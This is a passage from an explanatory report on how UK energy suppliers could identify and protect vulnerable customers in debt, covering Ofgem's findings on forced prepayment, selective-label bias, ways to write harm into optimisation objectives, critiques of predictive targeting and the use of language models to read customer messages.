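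British Gas also capped its interventions at four a year, so a household that ran out of credit twice a month would get help on at most one occasion in six. The cap affected only the people who lost their supply most often.

Ofgem sampled OVO customers whose entries on the Priority Services Register showed that they depended on their supply. Some of those who self-disconnected had received no communication from the company. Some of OVO's training documents were unclear or contradictory. These customers needed a call from OVO. A better way of predicting vulnerability would not have helped them, because the company already had the most important fact about them.

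During the investigation, OVO began making welfare visits to customers who had been off supply for more than 72 hours and had not replied to its messages. Three days is a reasonable wait if the customer may be on holiday, but much too long for someone who relies on an oxygen machine. A supplier could set the delay according to the codes on its register, sending someone within an hour or two to a home with life-supporting equipment.

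### Silence

A customer who doesn't answer may be ill, frightened of the debt or avoiding payment, or may have moved or never received the letters. Dawn stopped opening hers because she was overwhelmed, but the supplier's log would show the same unanswered messages for her as for the couple who threw theirs away. Software that reads what customers write can't distinguish these cases, because these customers have written nothing.

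OVO treats silence as a reason for concern in its welfare visits. In debt collection, a customer who doesn't respond to ten contact attempts moves closer to a forced prepayment meter. Each response makes sense for some households, but a supplier can't tell from silence alone which one a household needs.

A supplier can consider the consequences of guessing wrong about who is vulnerable. Suppose that one in ten customers who don't respond to their supplier is seriously ill. A £50 welfare visit to each of these customers would cost £500 for every ill person visited, which is cheap if the visit prevents a hospital stay. Imposing prepayment on all of them would mean that one in ten of the new meters goes to someone who is seriously ill. Weak signals such as silence, late payment and low energy use can therefore justify an offer of help without justifying enforcement.

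### How past decisions shape the data

Suppliers can observe which customers come to harm on prepayment only among those they have moved to it, and they didn't choose those customers at random. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the example of bail. A court wants to predict whether a defendant would commit a crime if released, but it can never learn this about the people it keeps in jail. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that doctors have the same problem when only some patients get a definitive test.

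In an invented example, a supplier has 10,000 customers in debt, 2,000 of whom are fragile in ways that staff notice on the phone but don't record. On prepayment, 40% of the fragile customers and 5% of the others would lose their supply for long periods. Staff quietly keep 90% of the fragile customers off prepayment and move everyone else onto it.

| | Moved to prepayment | Long losses of supply | Rate |
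|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier observes | 8,200 | 480 | 5.9% |
| If it moved everyone | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% |

A model trained on the observed cases would make prepayment look about twice as safe as it is. If the supplier then trusted the model and stopped staff from making exceptions, long losses would rise from 480 to 1,200.

Help can distort the data too. Suppose a supplier calls everyone who misses two payments and arranges a plan, and most of them recover. A model trained on the results might rate two missed payments as low risk, and the supplier might stop calling. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this as a separate problem because the past decision changed the outcome itself as well as which outcomes the supplier could see.

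Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to the people in it who most resemble those who are missing. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that this often fails when outcomes are recorded only for people who received a particular decision, a problem known as selective labels. It can fail even when the records contain every relevant fact. If past decision-makers always treated a group the same way, the sample contains nobody from that group who was treated differently, so there is nobody to give extra weight to. For example, suppliers that obey the ban on forced prepayment for homes with a child under two will collect no new evidence about how prepayment affects those families. A low number of recorded harms would then be a result of the ban, not a reason to relax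 it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' consistency as evidence in itself. If experienced staff nearly always spare a certain kind of customer, the model can treat such customers as likely to come to harm. This seems reasonable where staff are careful, but at British Gas some warrants went ahead despite risk markers and without a proper assessment. A model that learned from such decisions would repeat them.

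Another approach uses disagreement between decision-makers. If a strict adviser and a lenient one receive similar cases, the strict one's decisions show what might have happened to some customers whom the lenient one spared. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines what can be learned from such differences and finds that a precise answer requires assumptions that are often too strong. The approach might work for advisers in one call centre who take calls in turn, but it would work less well for comparing suppliers, because customers choose their supplier and may differ in ways that affect their risk.

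An experiment would be the cleanest solution, but nobody should impose prepayment on vulnerable people at random. A supplier could more easily justify randomly varying the help it gives. If it has too few staff to call every household that uses unusually little energy, it could choose at random whom to call first and record what it finds. Within a winter, it would have evidence of how many of those homes were cold, independent of its earlier guesses.

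### What closer monitoring costs in privacy

Detailed meter readings can show when people get up, go out and go away, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026) provides readings taken every 15 minutes, but cuts short the records of buildings that had just installed solar panels, because somebody who knew the installation date could have worked out which record belonged to which building. A supplier has less need to work out whose readings it holds, because it already has the customer's name and address.

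The same data could be used against the people it is supposed to protect. A supplier that knows when someone is usually at home can use that knowledge to time a welfare visit or a visit from a debt collector. If customers suspect this, the most anxious may refuse a smart meter, leaving the supplier with less data about the people it most needs to find.

But the most useful signals are not the most intrusive. A supplier can tell that a home has lost its supply from a single meter message, sent when the credit runs out. The Arizona method needs a year of daily totals and produces a much less certain result. The Queensland researchers replaced exact ages with ranges and addresses with small census areas, and still made predictions about as good as such limited data probably allow. Removing such details protects privacy less once the supplier links the scores back to named customers, as it must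 to offer them help.

Suppliers are supposed to offer extra credit to vulnerable customers who run out, but Ofgem found that British Gas applied standard limits to the amount and frequency of this credit instead of considering each person's circumstances. From 2023, customers who still owed money for earlier extra credit had to share their financial data through Open Banking, a system for giving companies access to bank records, before they could have more. British Gas normally turned down those who refused. Bank records would show what a customer can afford far better than a meter does, and some people would gladly share them to avoid a long interview. But a customer without power isn't in a good position to refuse, and Ofgem ruled that the process broke the rules.

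Customers who opt out of monitoring pose a harder problem. British Gas did not monitor them, and Ofgem cited this as an example of how the company's monitoring fell short. But ignoring their choice would also be wrong, especially if they understood it. A supplier could let them opt out of routine calls and detailed readings while keeping one alert for when their supply goes off.

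## How can protection from harm be written into an optimisation problem?

A supplier has to decide what to do about each household that owes it money. It can wait, send someone to visit, offer support such as a smaller repayment, switch the household to prepayment, or disconnect it. A program can choose among these actions once somebody has defined a good result. Several definitions are reasonable, and they can lead to opposite decisions about the same household.

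### Four ways to write the objective

Let $R_i(a)$ be the money a supplier expects to gain from taking action $a$ towards household $i$, after its own costs. Let $D_i(a)$ be the harm it expects the action to do, expressed in pounds. The most direct approach is to subtract one from the other and make the total as large as possible:

$$\max_a \sum_i \left[R_i(a_i) - \lambda D_i(a_i)\right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts against debt recovered. At 1, a pound of harm cancels a pound of recovered debt, and at 0, harm has no effect on the result. Someone has to choose this weight and decide how many pounds of harm to assign to a cold night or a stay in hospital.

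Ofgem's "do not install" list needs no price, because it bans the action:

$$\max_a \sum_i R_i(a_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i \notin \{\text{switch}, \text{disconnect}\} \text{ whenever } F_i = 1$$

Here $F_i$ is 1 if the supplier has flagged the household as vulnerable. Flagged households get complete protection, but for all the others the program optimises only for recovery.

A limit on risk can also protect households that nobody has flagged. The program again maximises recovery, but it may take an action only if

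$$P(\text{serious harm} \mid a_i, x_i) \le \varepsilon$$

where $x_i$ is what the supplier knows about the household and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, such as one in a thousand. Engineers call this a chance constraint. It depends on a good estimate of the probability, and it treats everything that meets the definition of serious harm as equally bad, so a week without heating could count the same as a death.

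The strictest approach puts harm first and recovery second:

$$\max_a \sum_i R_i(a_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i D_i(a_i) = \min_b \sum_i D_i(b_i)$$

The program chooses the actions with the least expected harm and uses money only to break ties. Exact ties are rare, so money would hardly ever affect the choice.

### When is a visit worth its cost?

An invented example shows how these formulations differ. Switching a household to prepayment recovers £450 more than waiting. If someone in the home is medically dependent on electricity, switching also causes harm valued at £30,000. A visit costs £60 and detects 80% of dependent households, with no false alarms. The supplier waits if the visitor finds a dependent person and otherwise switches the household.

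Ofgem's rules forbid involuntary prepayment for debts below £200 and require a visit before it in other cases, so a British supplier could not lawfully switch anyone immediately. The example treats the visit as optional in order to work out when it is worth £60.

Let $p$ be the probability, before any visit, that the household is dependent. Waiting counts as zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the other two choices are worth

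$$\text{switch at once:} \quad 450 - 30{,}000p$$

$$\text{visit first:} \quad -60 + 450(1 - 0.8p) - 30{,}000(0.2p) = 390 - 6{,}360p$$

After a visit, the supplier still recovers £450 unless the visitor finds a dependent person, but the visitor misses one dependent household in five. Switching at once is the best choice only while

$$450 - 30{,}000p > 390 - 6{,}360p, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{60}{23{,}640} \approx 0.25\%$$

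Visiting is better than waiting when $p$ is below $390/6{,}360$, or about 6.1%. Above that, waiting is better because the harm to the dependent households that the visitor misses outweighs the money recovered from the rest.

If the harm is instead valued at £300,000, switching is worth $450 - 300{,}000p$ and visiting is worth $390 - 60{,}360p$, so the thresholds fall to about 0.025% and 0.65%.

| Chance of dependency | Best choice if harm is £30,000 | Best choice if harm is £300,000 |
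|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Switch | Switch |
| 0.1% | Switch | Visit |
| 1% | Visit | Wait |
| 10% | Wait | Wait |

A better prediction wouldn't resolve the disagreement in the middle rows, because the chance of dependency is the same in both columns. Those rows probably matter most in practice. British Gas found a vulnerability at about 7% of the homes its agents visited in 2022. If we guess that one in seven of those vulnerabilities involved medical dependence, the average chance across the visited homes would be about 1%.

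The best decision also depends on which actions are available. Suppose an affordable repayment plan would recover £200 more than waiting and do no harm. Switching or visiting would then have to be worth more than £200, instead of more than zero, and the supplier could offer the plan whenever a visitor found a dependent person. At the £30,000 valuation, the upper threshold falls from 6.1% to about 3.1%. A program that lacked this option would visit and usually switch households with a 5% chance of dependency, although offering them the plan would be better. Disconnection would only be worth adding if it recovered much more than prepayment, since it does at least as much harm.

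The next table applies all four formulations to households that nobody has flagged and that can't be offered a plan. It uses the £30,000 valuation and a risk limit of one in a thousand.

| Formulation | 0.1% chance of dependency | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery minus expected harm | Switch | Visit | Wait |
| Ban for flagged households | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| Limit on the risk of harm | Switch | Wait | Wait |
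| Harm first | Wait | Wait | Wait |

Under the ban, the program never orders a visit. A visit costs £60 and can only reveal a reason to give up £450, so it cannot improve the result for a program whose only objective is recovery. A regulator that relies on a ban therefore has to require the visits separately, as Ofgem does.

With the risk limit, the program waits at 1% because even a visit would leave a 0.2% chance of harm, twice the limit. Putting harm first makes the program wait in every case. It would give up £450 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dependency, or 3p of expected harm. The example also treats waiting as harmless, but in reality the debt grows and some families ration their heating to pay it. If the program counted those harms, it would offer support to everyone support could help at all, whatever the cost.

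### A perfect record on a poor register

A ban can only protect the households on the register. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 indebted households, 100 are vulnerable. The register lists 60 of them and 90 other households, so 40 vulnerable households are among the 850 it leaves out. The supplier obeys the ban and switches a quarter of the unlisted households, about 212 homes. If the unlisted vulnerable households have the same one-in-four chance of being chosen as the rest, it switches about 10 of them. If the supplier's scoring doubles that chance, perhaps because vulnerable households answer fewer letters, it switches about 20.

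In both cases the supplier reports zero breaches, because only switching a registered household counts as a breach. It would still report zero if the register were half as long, with 30 vulnerable households and 45 others, but switching a quarter of the unlisted households would then affect 17 or 18 vulnerable ones. The 212 switches recover about £95,000 in total, so if harm to a medically dependent household is valued at £30,000, harm to four of them would outweigh the money recovered.

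This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens, all of which could affect a debt system.

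The simplest form of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, comes from ordinary error. A supplier that switches the households with the lowest risk scores will pick some that are safe and some whose risk the score underestimates. If the errors vary as much as the true risk does, a household that scores two points safer than average will typically be only one point safer. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no imperfect measure can avoid this.

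In the extremal variant, a pattern that holds for most cases fails at the extremes. Customers who rarely call their supplier usually have few problems, but someone who never calls or answers may be too ill to do so. A program that learned from typical customers and then looked for the quietest ones would find people who are too ill to make contact as well as people with few problems.

The causal variant arises when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Suppose customers who have given an email address come to less harm, because organised people tend to give one. A supplier that collected everyone's address would improve its figures without making anyone safer.

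In the adversarial variant, people pursue goals of their own. A manager whose bonus depends on avoiding breaches has a reason not to ask questions that would add households to the register. Customers may also learn which answers stop enforcement, though the prepayment scandal suggests that unrecorded illness was a bigger problem than invented illness.

Optimising a poor measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that which of these happens depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. If large gaps are common enough (a "long tail" in statistics), optimising the measure further can make things worse. Debt recovery seems to fit the harmful case because, for most households, the money recovered is a fair guide to whether a switch was worthwhile, but for a few it is wrong by tens or hundreds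 of thousands of pounds.

### When the objective leaves something out

An objective can also omit something valuable, as one that includes only debt recovery omits safety. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, such an omission must lead to a bad outcome.

In their model, a person values $L$ features of the world, which for a supplier might include money recovered, customers' safety and customers' trust. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every feature of the state $s$. Resources are limited, so the state must satisfy $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every feature. Each feature $k$ can't fall below a floor, $b_k$. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the features, and the machine pursues it as far as the limits allow.

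If a feature omitted from the machine's objective is still above its floor, the machine can raise its score by reducing that feature slightly and using the freed resources on one that the objective includes. So if the process converges, every omitted feature is at its floor.

The main theorem concerns how bad this can get. Choose any level of utility $u$, however low. If the floor of an omitted feature is low enough, the machine will eventually bring the person's utility down to $u$ or below. This is true of every incomplete objective of this kind if and only if the set

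$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact for every $u$. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds, under some further conditions, when each feature matters less, relative to its cost, the more of it there is.

Suppose a supplier has 100 hours of staff time a week to divide between collecting debts ($c$) and checking on customers ($s$), and the value of the result is $\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{s}$. It starts with 10 hours of collecting and 90 of checking, which gives a value of 12.6. A program designed only to collect more debt moves hours from checking to collecting. The value rises to 14.1 when the hours are equal, then falls to 10 when no hours are left for checking. Because the wrong objective helps at first, a short trial would make it look like a success. Zhuang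 and Hadfield-Menell find a similar rise and fall in a model of an online content recommender.

The theorem does not prove that every debt program will be disastrous. In the staffing example, the damage stops at 10 because checking can't fall below zero hours. Real suppliers also stop short of the extreme, because debts are finite and regulators intervene. Safety and recovery do not always compete for the same resources, since an affordable plan can improve both. The low-floor assumption fits best, because the worst outcome for a household is a death.

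Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two main remedies. One is to make the machine leave unchanged any features omitted from its objective. This works in the model, but a supplier would need to know what it had omitted, or else change very little. The other is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals. This can guarantee improvement if the objective always includes the features that matter most at the time, the machine doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that discuss reducing the risk from a badly specified objective by limiting how strongly a system optimises.

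Speed is a concern with smart meters because a supplier could switch thousands of homes in an afternoon. If it switched 100 first and waited a month to see who lost supply, it could correct the objective before using it on the rest.

### Treating the objective as uncertain

Another remedy is to make the program treat its objective as uncertain. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a machine should treat the objective its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

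Their example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer tests it on grass and dirt, and doesn't think of lava. An objective that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in those tests as one that ignores it, so the tests give the robot no reason to believe that lava is safe. The robot rates each possible set of weights $w$ by

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

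Here $\tilde{w}$ is the objective the designer wrote, and $\tilde{M}$ is the setting it was meant for. $\tilde{\phi}$ describes how a robot following $\tilde{w}$ would behave in that setting, and $\beta$ is how competent the designer is assumed to be. $P(w)$ is how plausible $w$ seemed beforehand, and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ keeps an objective from looking plausible merely because it scores everything highly. A set of weights $w$ is therefore likely to be what the designer wanted if the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ produces in the original setting scores well under $w$.

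To account for the robot's uncertainty about its objective, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the path that does best under the worst plausible objective. They note that if it averaged over the possible objectives instead, it would behave exactly as if it were certain of the average.

A debt program could do something similar. Suppose its designers were thinking of customers who could pay but didn't, and wrote an objective with no penalty for medical harm. The table gives each action's value in pounds for a household with a 1% chance of dependency, under three harm valuations, all consistent with what the designers wrote.

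| | Harm £0 | Harm £30,000 | Harm £300,000 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 450 | 150 | −2,550 | −650 | −2,550 |
| Visit first | 386 | 326 | −214 | 166 | −214 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that optimises for the average outcome selects a visit to the household, as it would if the harm were known to be £110,000, whereas one that optimises for the worst case selects waiting.

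Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids anything unfamiliar will also avoid good things. Adding a valuation of £30 million to the table would make the worst-case program leave almost every debtor alone. The answer also depends on what each action is compared with. The later paper *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several versions of the method, one of which compares rewards with a chosen baseline. Waiting looks safe in the table because it is the baseline, but it would not look safe if one of the valuations included the harm of a growing debt.

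The experiments took place in small grid worlds, which are very different from a call centre, but one result is still relevant to suppliers. The method worked well when the designer's objective used the robot's raw sensor readings, but much less well when software first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the robot then had to infer what the designer wanted from behaviour planned on the sorted map instead of the readings. A vulnerability flag sorts households in the same way before the program makes its decision, and a cautious program can't recover the details that the flag has discarded.

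### Asking a person and checking at random

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be important. A supplier could let its program act alone where all reasonable valuations lead to the same action, and pass the other cases to a person. In the example, the £30,000 and £300,000 valuations both lead to switching below 0.025%, visiting between 0.25% and 0.65%, and waiting above 6.1%. A person would decide the cases between 0.025% and 0.25% and between 0.65% and 6.1%.

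The person needs information that the program lacks. If a check costs $k$ pounds and detects a share $d$ of dependent households, it is better than switching at once only when

$$d\,p\,(H - 450) > k$$

where $H$ is the value of the harm. The £60 visit passes this test once $p$ exceeds 0.25%. A desk review that costs £10 but finds only 5% of dependent households, because the reviewer reads the same records as the program, passes it only above 0.68%. The cheap review is worse value, even though it would let the supplier say that a person had approved every case.

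Random audits deal with a different problem, which is that the supplier doesn't know how many vulnerable households it has switched. In the example with the register, it switched 212 homes, 10 of them vulnerable, and reported no breaches. Suppose it visited 50 of the 212 at random, for £3,000, and the visitors noticed 80% of vulnerabilities. They would find at least one vulnerable household almost nine times in ten. On average they would find about two, which would suggest a rough total of 10 among the 212, a far better estimate than the zero the supplier reported.

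The homes to visit have to be chosen at random, because visiting those that already look risky provides little information about the others. Visits also have an advantage over PwC's audit of British Gas, which chose its cases at random but relied on the company's files. Visiting some of the households that the supplier left alone would give a fairer estimate of $p$ and avoid part of the selective labels problem.

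### Predicting risk and predicting the effect of an action

The examples so far assume that switching harms a medically dependent household and nobody else. In practice a supplier has to predict what its action would change, which is not the same as predicting who is at risk. Statisticians write $Y^{(1)}$ for what happens to someone who receives an action and $Y^{(0)}$ for what happens otherwise. The risk is the expected value of $Y^{(0)}$, and the effect of the action on people with characteristics $x$ is

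$$\tau(x) = E\left[Y^{(1)} - Y^{(0)} \mid X = x\right]$$

Switching Dawn to prepayment would raise her chance of losing her heating next month from 1% to 15%. Suppose her neighbour, who already rations gas, has a 20% chance on credit and a 22% chance on prepayment. A program that protects the household at greatest risk would switch Dawn instead of her neighbour, adding 14 percentage points of risk to avoid adding 2. The neighbour does need help, but keeping her on credit would help her very little.

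In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use deciding whether to carry an umbrella as an example of a decision that needs only a prediction. Carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, and its benefit is obvious. They found no real decision about people that was this simple.

A project in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a good test because its builders were careful and open about the gap. The county helps tenants facing eviction pay their rent, first come, first served. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built to find tenants who might become homeless, including those who never applied. The model uses about 7,000 facts per person from records of evictions, health services and welfare programmes. Each month it lists the 100 tenants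 it predicts are most likely to use homelessness services within a year, since the county can help about 100.

About 2% of all the tenants facing eviction later used homelessness services, compared with about 20% of the 100 people the model chose. Helping those who had waited longest, which approximates the existing system, would have reached a group in which only 3% used them. A simple rule that picked the people who had been homeless most recently achieved 15%, so most of the gain was available without machine learning. The researchers also ran the model on live data for a year without acting on its list. Of the 100 people it chose, 22 used homelessness services, and 17 of those had neither asked for help nor received any.

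The model identified 55% of people who became homeless again but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time, although the two groups were about the same size. In one month the researchers examined, more than 80% of the people who received help under the existing system had never been homeless, so following the model would move money away from this group. A supplier's model might similarly find customers with a long record of trouble and miss Dawn, who always paid until her husband died.

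Even a perfect forecast of homelessness would not show which tenants a rent payment would keep housed. The people on the model's list were 100 times as likely as other tenants to have had a recent mental health crisis. Paying their arrears might keep many of them housed, or it might do little because rent was not the main problem. Vajiac and colleagues say that historical records can't be used to determine which is true, and they planned a randomised trial.

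The model could still do better than the waiting list, even if payments worked much less well for the people it picks. The researchers cite a Chicago study in which people who called for help when money was available were 76% less likely to become homeless over the next six months than those who called when it had run out. Suppose the effect is the same for the people Allegheny County now helps, 3% of whom would otherwise become homeless. Helping 100 of them would prevent about 2.3 cases. Among 100 people with a 20% risk, payments would prevent more than that if they cut the risk by at least 12%, to 17.6% or lower. Only a trial would show whether payments do work less well for the people the model picks.

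Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared choosing people by risk with choosing them by estimated effect, using data from five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk tended to benefit more, but benefits also varied a lot in ways that risk did not explain. Choosing by estimated effect did much better, even when the estimates were somewhat biased and when the policymaker gave extra weight to the worst off.

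However, Sharma and Wilder got these results by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance, to simulate accurate estimates. Without this help, the data in most of the trials was not good enough to predict effects accurately. All five trials also studied interventions meant to help people. A supplier with little evidence could reasonably offer support first to those at greatest risk. But prepayment can itself cause the harm, so using the same shortcut to decide whom to protect from it would often protect the wrong household.

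### Should suppliers use predictions at all?

Wang and colleagues object to the whole approach. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They identify seven flaws. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the predicted outcome is often a poor measure of what matters, and the training data rarely matches the people the system is used on. Human lives are also hard to predict, errors fall unevenly on different groups, people adapt their behaviour to the system, and a proper way to challenge its decisions would cost much of the money it was supposed to save.

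Wang and colleagues looked for these seven flaws in eight important systems, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. The eight cases are not a random sample, and some of the evidence is circumstantial, so the result doesn't prove that every such system has all seven flaws. But they also argue that a system needs more justification when it imposes a burden, when the consequences are severe and when people can't go elsewhere. Choosing households for forced prepayment meets all three conditions.

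The best reply is that the alternative has flaws too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* recommends comparing a model with what an organisation would otherwise do, which is usually to apply crude categories. The paper cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising scheme that used data to guide its staff raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. It also cites a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which missed 67% of patients with the condition while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

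Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison for St. Louis, Missouri, in *Beyond Eviction Prediction*. They used risk scores to plan routes for simulated caseworkers looking for tenants who might face eviction. The caseworkers reached 8.5% more eviction-prone properties than by concentrating on high-risk neighbourhoods, and 28% more than by visiting buildings with recent evictions. The gain over the neighbourhood approach is modest, and the study did not measure how many evictions the visits would prevent.

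The energy example can show what a prediction would have to achieve. Suppose 1% of indebted households are medically dependent, and the harm is again £30,000. A supplier that visits everyone before switching gains £326 per household after allowing for harm. Suppose a model instead lets it divide the households into a low-risk 90%, of whom 0.2% are dependent, and a high-risk 10%, of whom 8.2% are. If it switches the first group without a visit and neither visits nor switches the second, it gains an average of £351 per household.

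The model is worth £25 per household, but only if its estimates are right. If the true figure in the low-risk group were 0.32% instead of 0.2%, the supplier would do better to visit everyone. Few suppliers have the data to detect that difference, which is about one household in a thousand. A model that only decided which homes to visit first would be much safer, because a mistake would mean a delayed or wasted visit instead of a meter in the wrong home.

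Wang and colleagues therefore argue persuasively against using predictions to select people for enforcement, but less persuasively against using them to offer help. They accept that a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, and they suggest evaluating decisions by their effects, returning to decisions based on categories, or using a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard. A lottery could fairly allocate a limited number of visits, but using one to decide who is forced onto prepayment would be much harder to defend.

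### Should anyone put a price on harm?

Many people will dislike the £30,000 figure used in these examples. It seems wrong to let a company weigh a sick person's safety against a £450 debt, especially since the company keeps the money while somebody else bears the harm.

But every rule that allows some enforcement implies a price for harm. A risk limit of one in a thousand makes the supplier visit a household instead of switching it once $p$ passes 0.1%. At that point the supplier gives up about £60 to remove a 0.08% chance of harm, which is consistent with valuing the harm at about £75,000. Once $p$ passes 0.5%, the limit makes the supplier wait instead of visiting. It then gives up £388 to remove a 0.1% chance of harm, which implies a value of about £388,000. The same limit therefore implies two very different prices, even if the regulator chose it to avoid pricing harm. The ban on switching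 flagged households implies an unlimited price for harm to those on the register and a price of zero for harm to the rest.

An explicit price can also turn part of a moral argument into a factual one. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million when they assess road safety schemes. If death were the only harm, a price of £30,000 would imply a 1.5% chance that switching a dependent household kills someone, and £300,000 would imply a 15% chance. Doctors could say which figure was closer to the real risk, but they couldn't settle how much a week of fear or cold should count.

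The complaint about who bears the harm is harder to answer. A supplier that counted only Ofgem's standard £1,000 payment for an unsafe installation, and expected to pay it every time, would switch households without a visit whenever the chance of dependency was below 13.6%. Fines and bad publicity make the supplier's cost higher, but the calculation suggests why a company's own losses are a poor measure of harm. If the objective includes a price on harm, that price should reflect what the household loses, and someone other than the supplier should set it.

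A price is also easy to change. If a manager cut it from £30,000 to £3,000, the threshold for switching at once would rise from 0.25% to 2.9%, and customers could not tell. Removing a ban on switching homes with a ventilator would be more visible. This is a good reason to keep the ban for known medical dependence, use a published price for households whose circumstances are uncertain, and require the regulator's consent to change either.

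## Can language models judge vulnerability case by case?

A flag, a score and a price on harm all reduce vulnerability to something a program can compare. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could instead apply Ofgem's broad definition directly to a customer's messages, call transcripts and account notes. Nobody would first have to turn the definition into a list of ages and diagnoses.

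Using language models to judge vulnerability case by case would remove much of the cost that favours rules over standards. A model can read a whole file for pennies, so a supplier could afford to have every account read before each step on the debt path. The model might also notice vulnerability that lists miss. According to *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (2026), programs that search medical notes with hand-written rules often overlook hardship because the rules are fixed. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Customer Engagement Toolkit* (2025) warns that relying on people to identify themselves as vulnerable often doesn't work. Customers don't use official wording, but they may mention a funeral or a hospital appointment while complaining about a bill.

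### From a message to a decision

A sensible system might work like this:

1. The program gathers the supplier's messages, call transcripts, notes, register entries and meter alerts for the household, with their dates.
2. The prompt (the model's written instructions) sets out Ofgem's definition, the "do not install" list and the action the supplier is considering. It asks what that action would do to this household.
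3. The model lists the relevant facts, quotes the sentence each one came from, and gives other plausible readings.
4. The model estimates the chance that the household meets the standard. The supplier checks these estimates against cases it has investigated. Of the households rated at 30%, about 30% should turn out to be vulnerable.
5. A person decides whenever the model finds a sign of vulnerability, is unsure, or has too little to read.

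Suppose Dawn had replied to one of the supplier's texts in September, a few weeks before it switched her meter: "cant sort this now, been all over the place since march and kais chest is bad again. pls stop ringing".

A keyword search for "asthma" or "bereaved" would find nothing. A model could work out that Kai probably lives with Dawn and has a recurring chest problem, and that something happened in March. If the notes show that a man always used to phone about the account and that payments stopped that month, the model could suggest a death or a separation. But Kai might be an adult with a cold, and Dawn might have started a demanding job in March. She may have asked for the calls to stop because she is overwhelmed by the debt or because she is avoiding it.

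The model might estimate a 60% chance that someone in the home has a chronic respiratory illness, and report no evidence about whether Dawn could afford her energy on prepayment. The supplier should then delay the switch to prepayment, and a member of staff could text her one question about Kai's health. The model could not settle whether asthma belongs on Ofgem's first or second list, because the guidance is unclear. It would probably give an answer anyway, so the supplier has to decide and write its decision into the prompt. The member of staff should also check the quoted sentences, because a model's stated reasons do not reliably show how it reached its answer.

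### How accurate are they?

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how well language models judge vulnerability among people in energy debt. The closest evidence comes from a benefits department, a bank, hospitals and homelessness services.

The DWP runs about 25,000 letters a day through a tool that looks for eight kinds of vulnerability, including suicide risk, domestic abuse and financial hardship. The tool's public record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025), identifies the model as BART, which is very small by current standards. BART estimates whether a letter implies a statement such as "this person is in financial hardship". Staff read the flagged letters and decide what to do.

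Before launch, the developers tested the tool on at least 15 invented documents for each theme, some public examples and two real letters. It made no mistakes, but a tool that missed one letter in ten would still get 15 out of 15 right about a fifth of the time. After launch, staff reviewed its output daily and adjusted the tool, which improved its precision, the share of flags that are correct. To find letters the tool had missed, they would have had to read some it had not flagged.

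The DWP has published error rates for a program that is simpler than a language model and works by weighting words and phrases. It screens about 2 million online messages a month from people on Universal Credit for signs of a risk of harm. According to *Urgent Journal Messages* (2025), the program caught 79.7% of urgent messages in 2024, but only 15.3% of its flags were correct. That is tolerable when a caseworker can dismiss a false alarm after a minute's reading. However, the 79.7% may be too high. The staff who labelled the training messages had looked only at those containing certain keywords, so an urgent message without any of them could count as non-urgent. A language model tested on the same labels would score worse for finding urgent messages that the staff had never seen.

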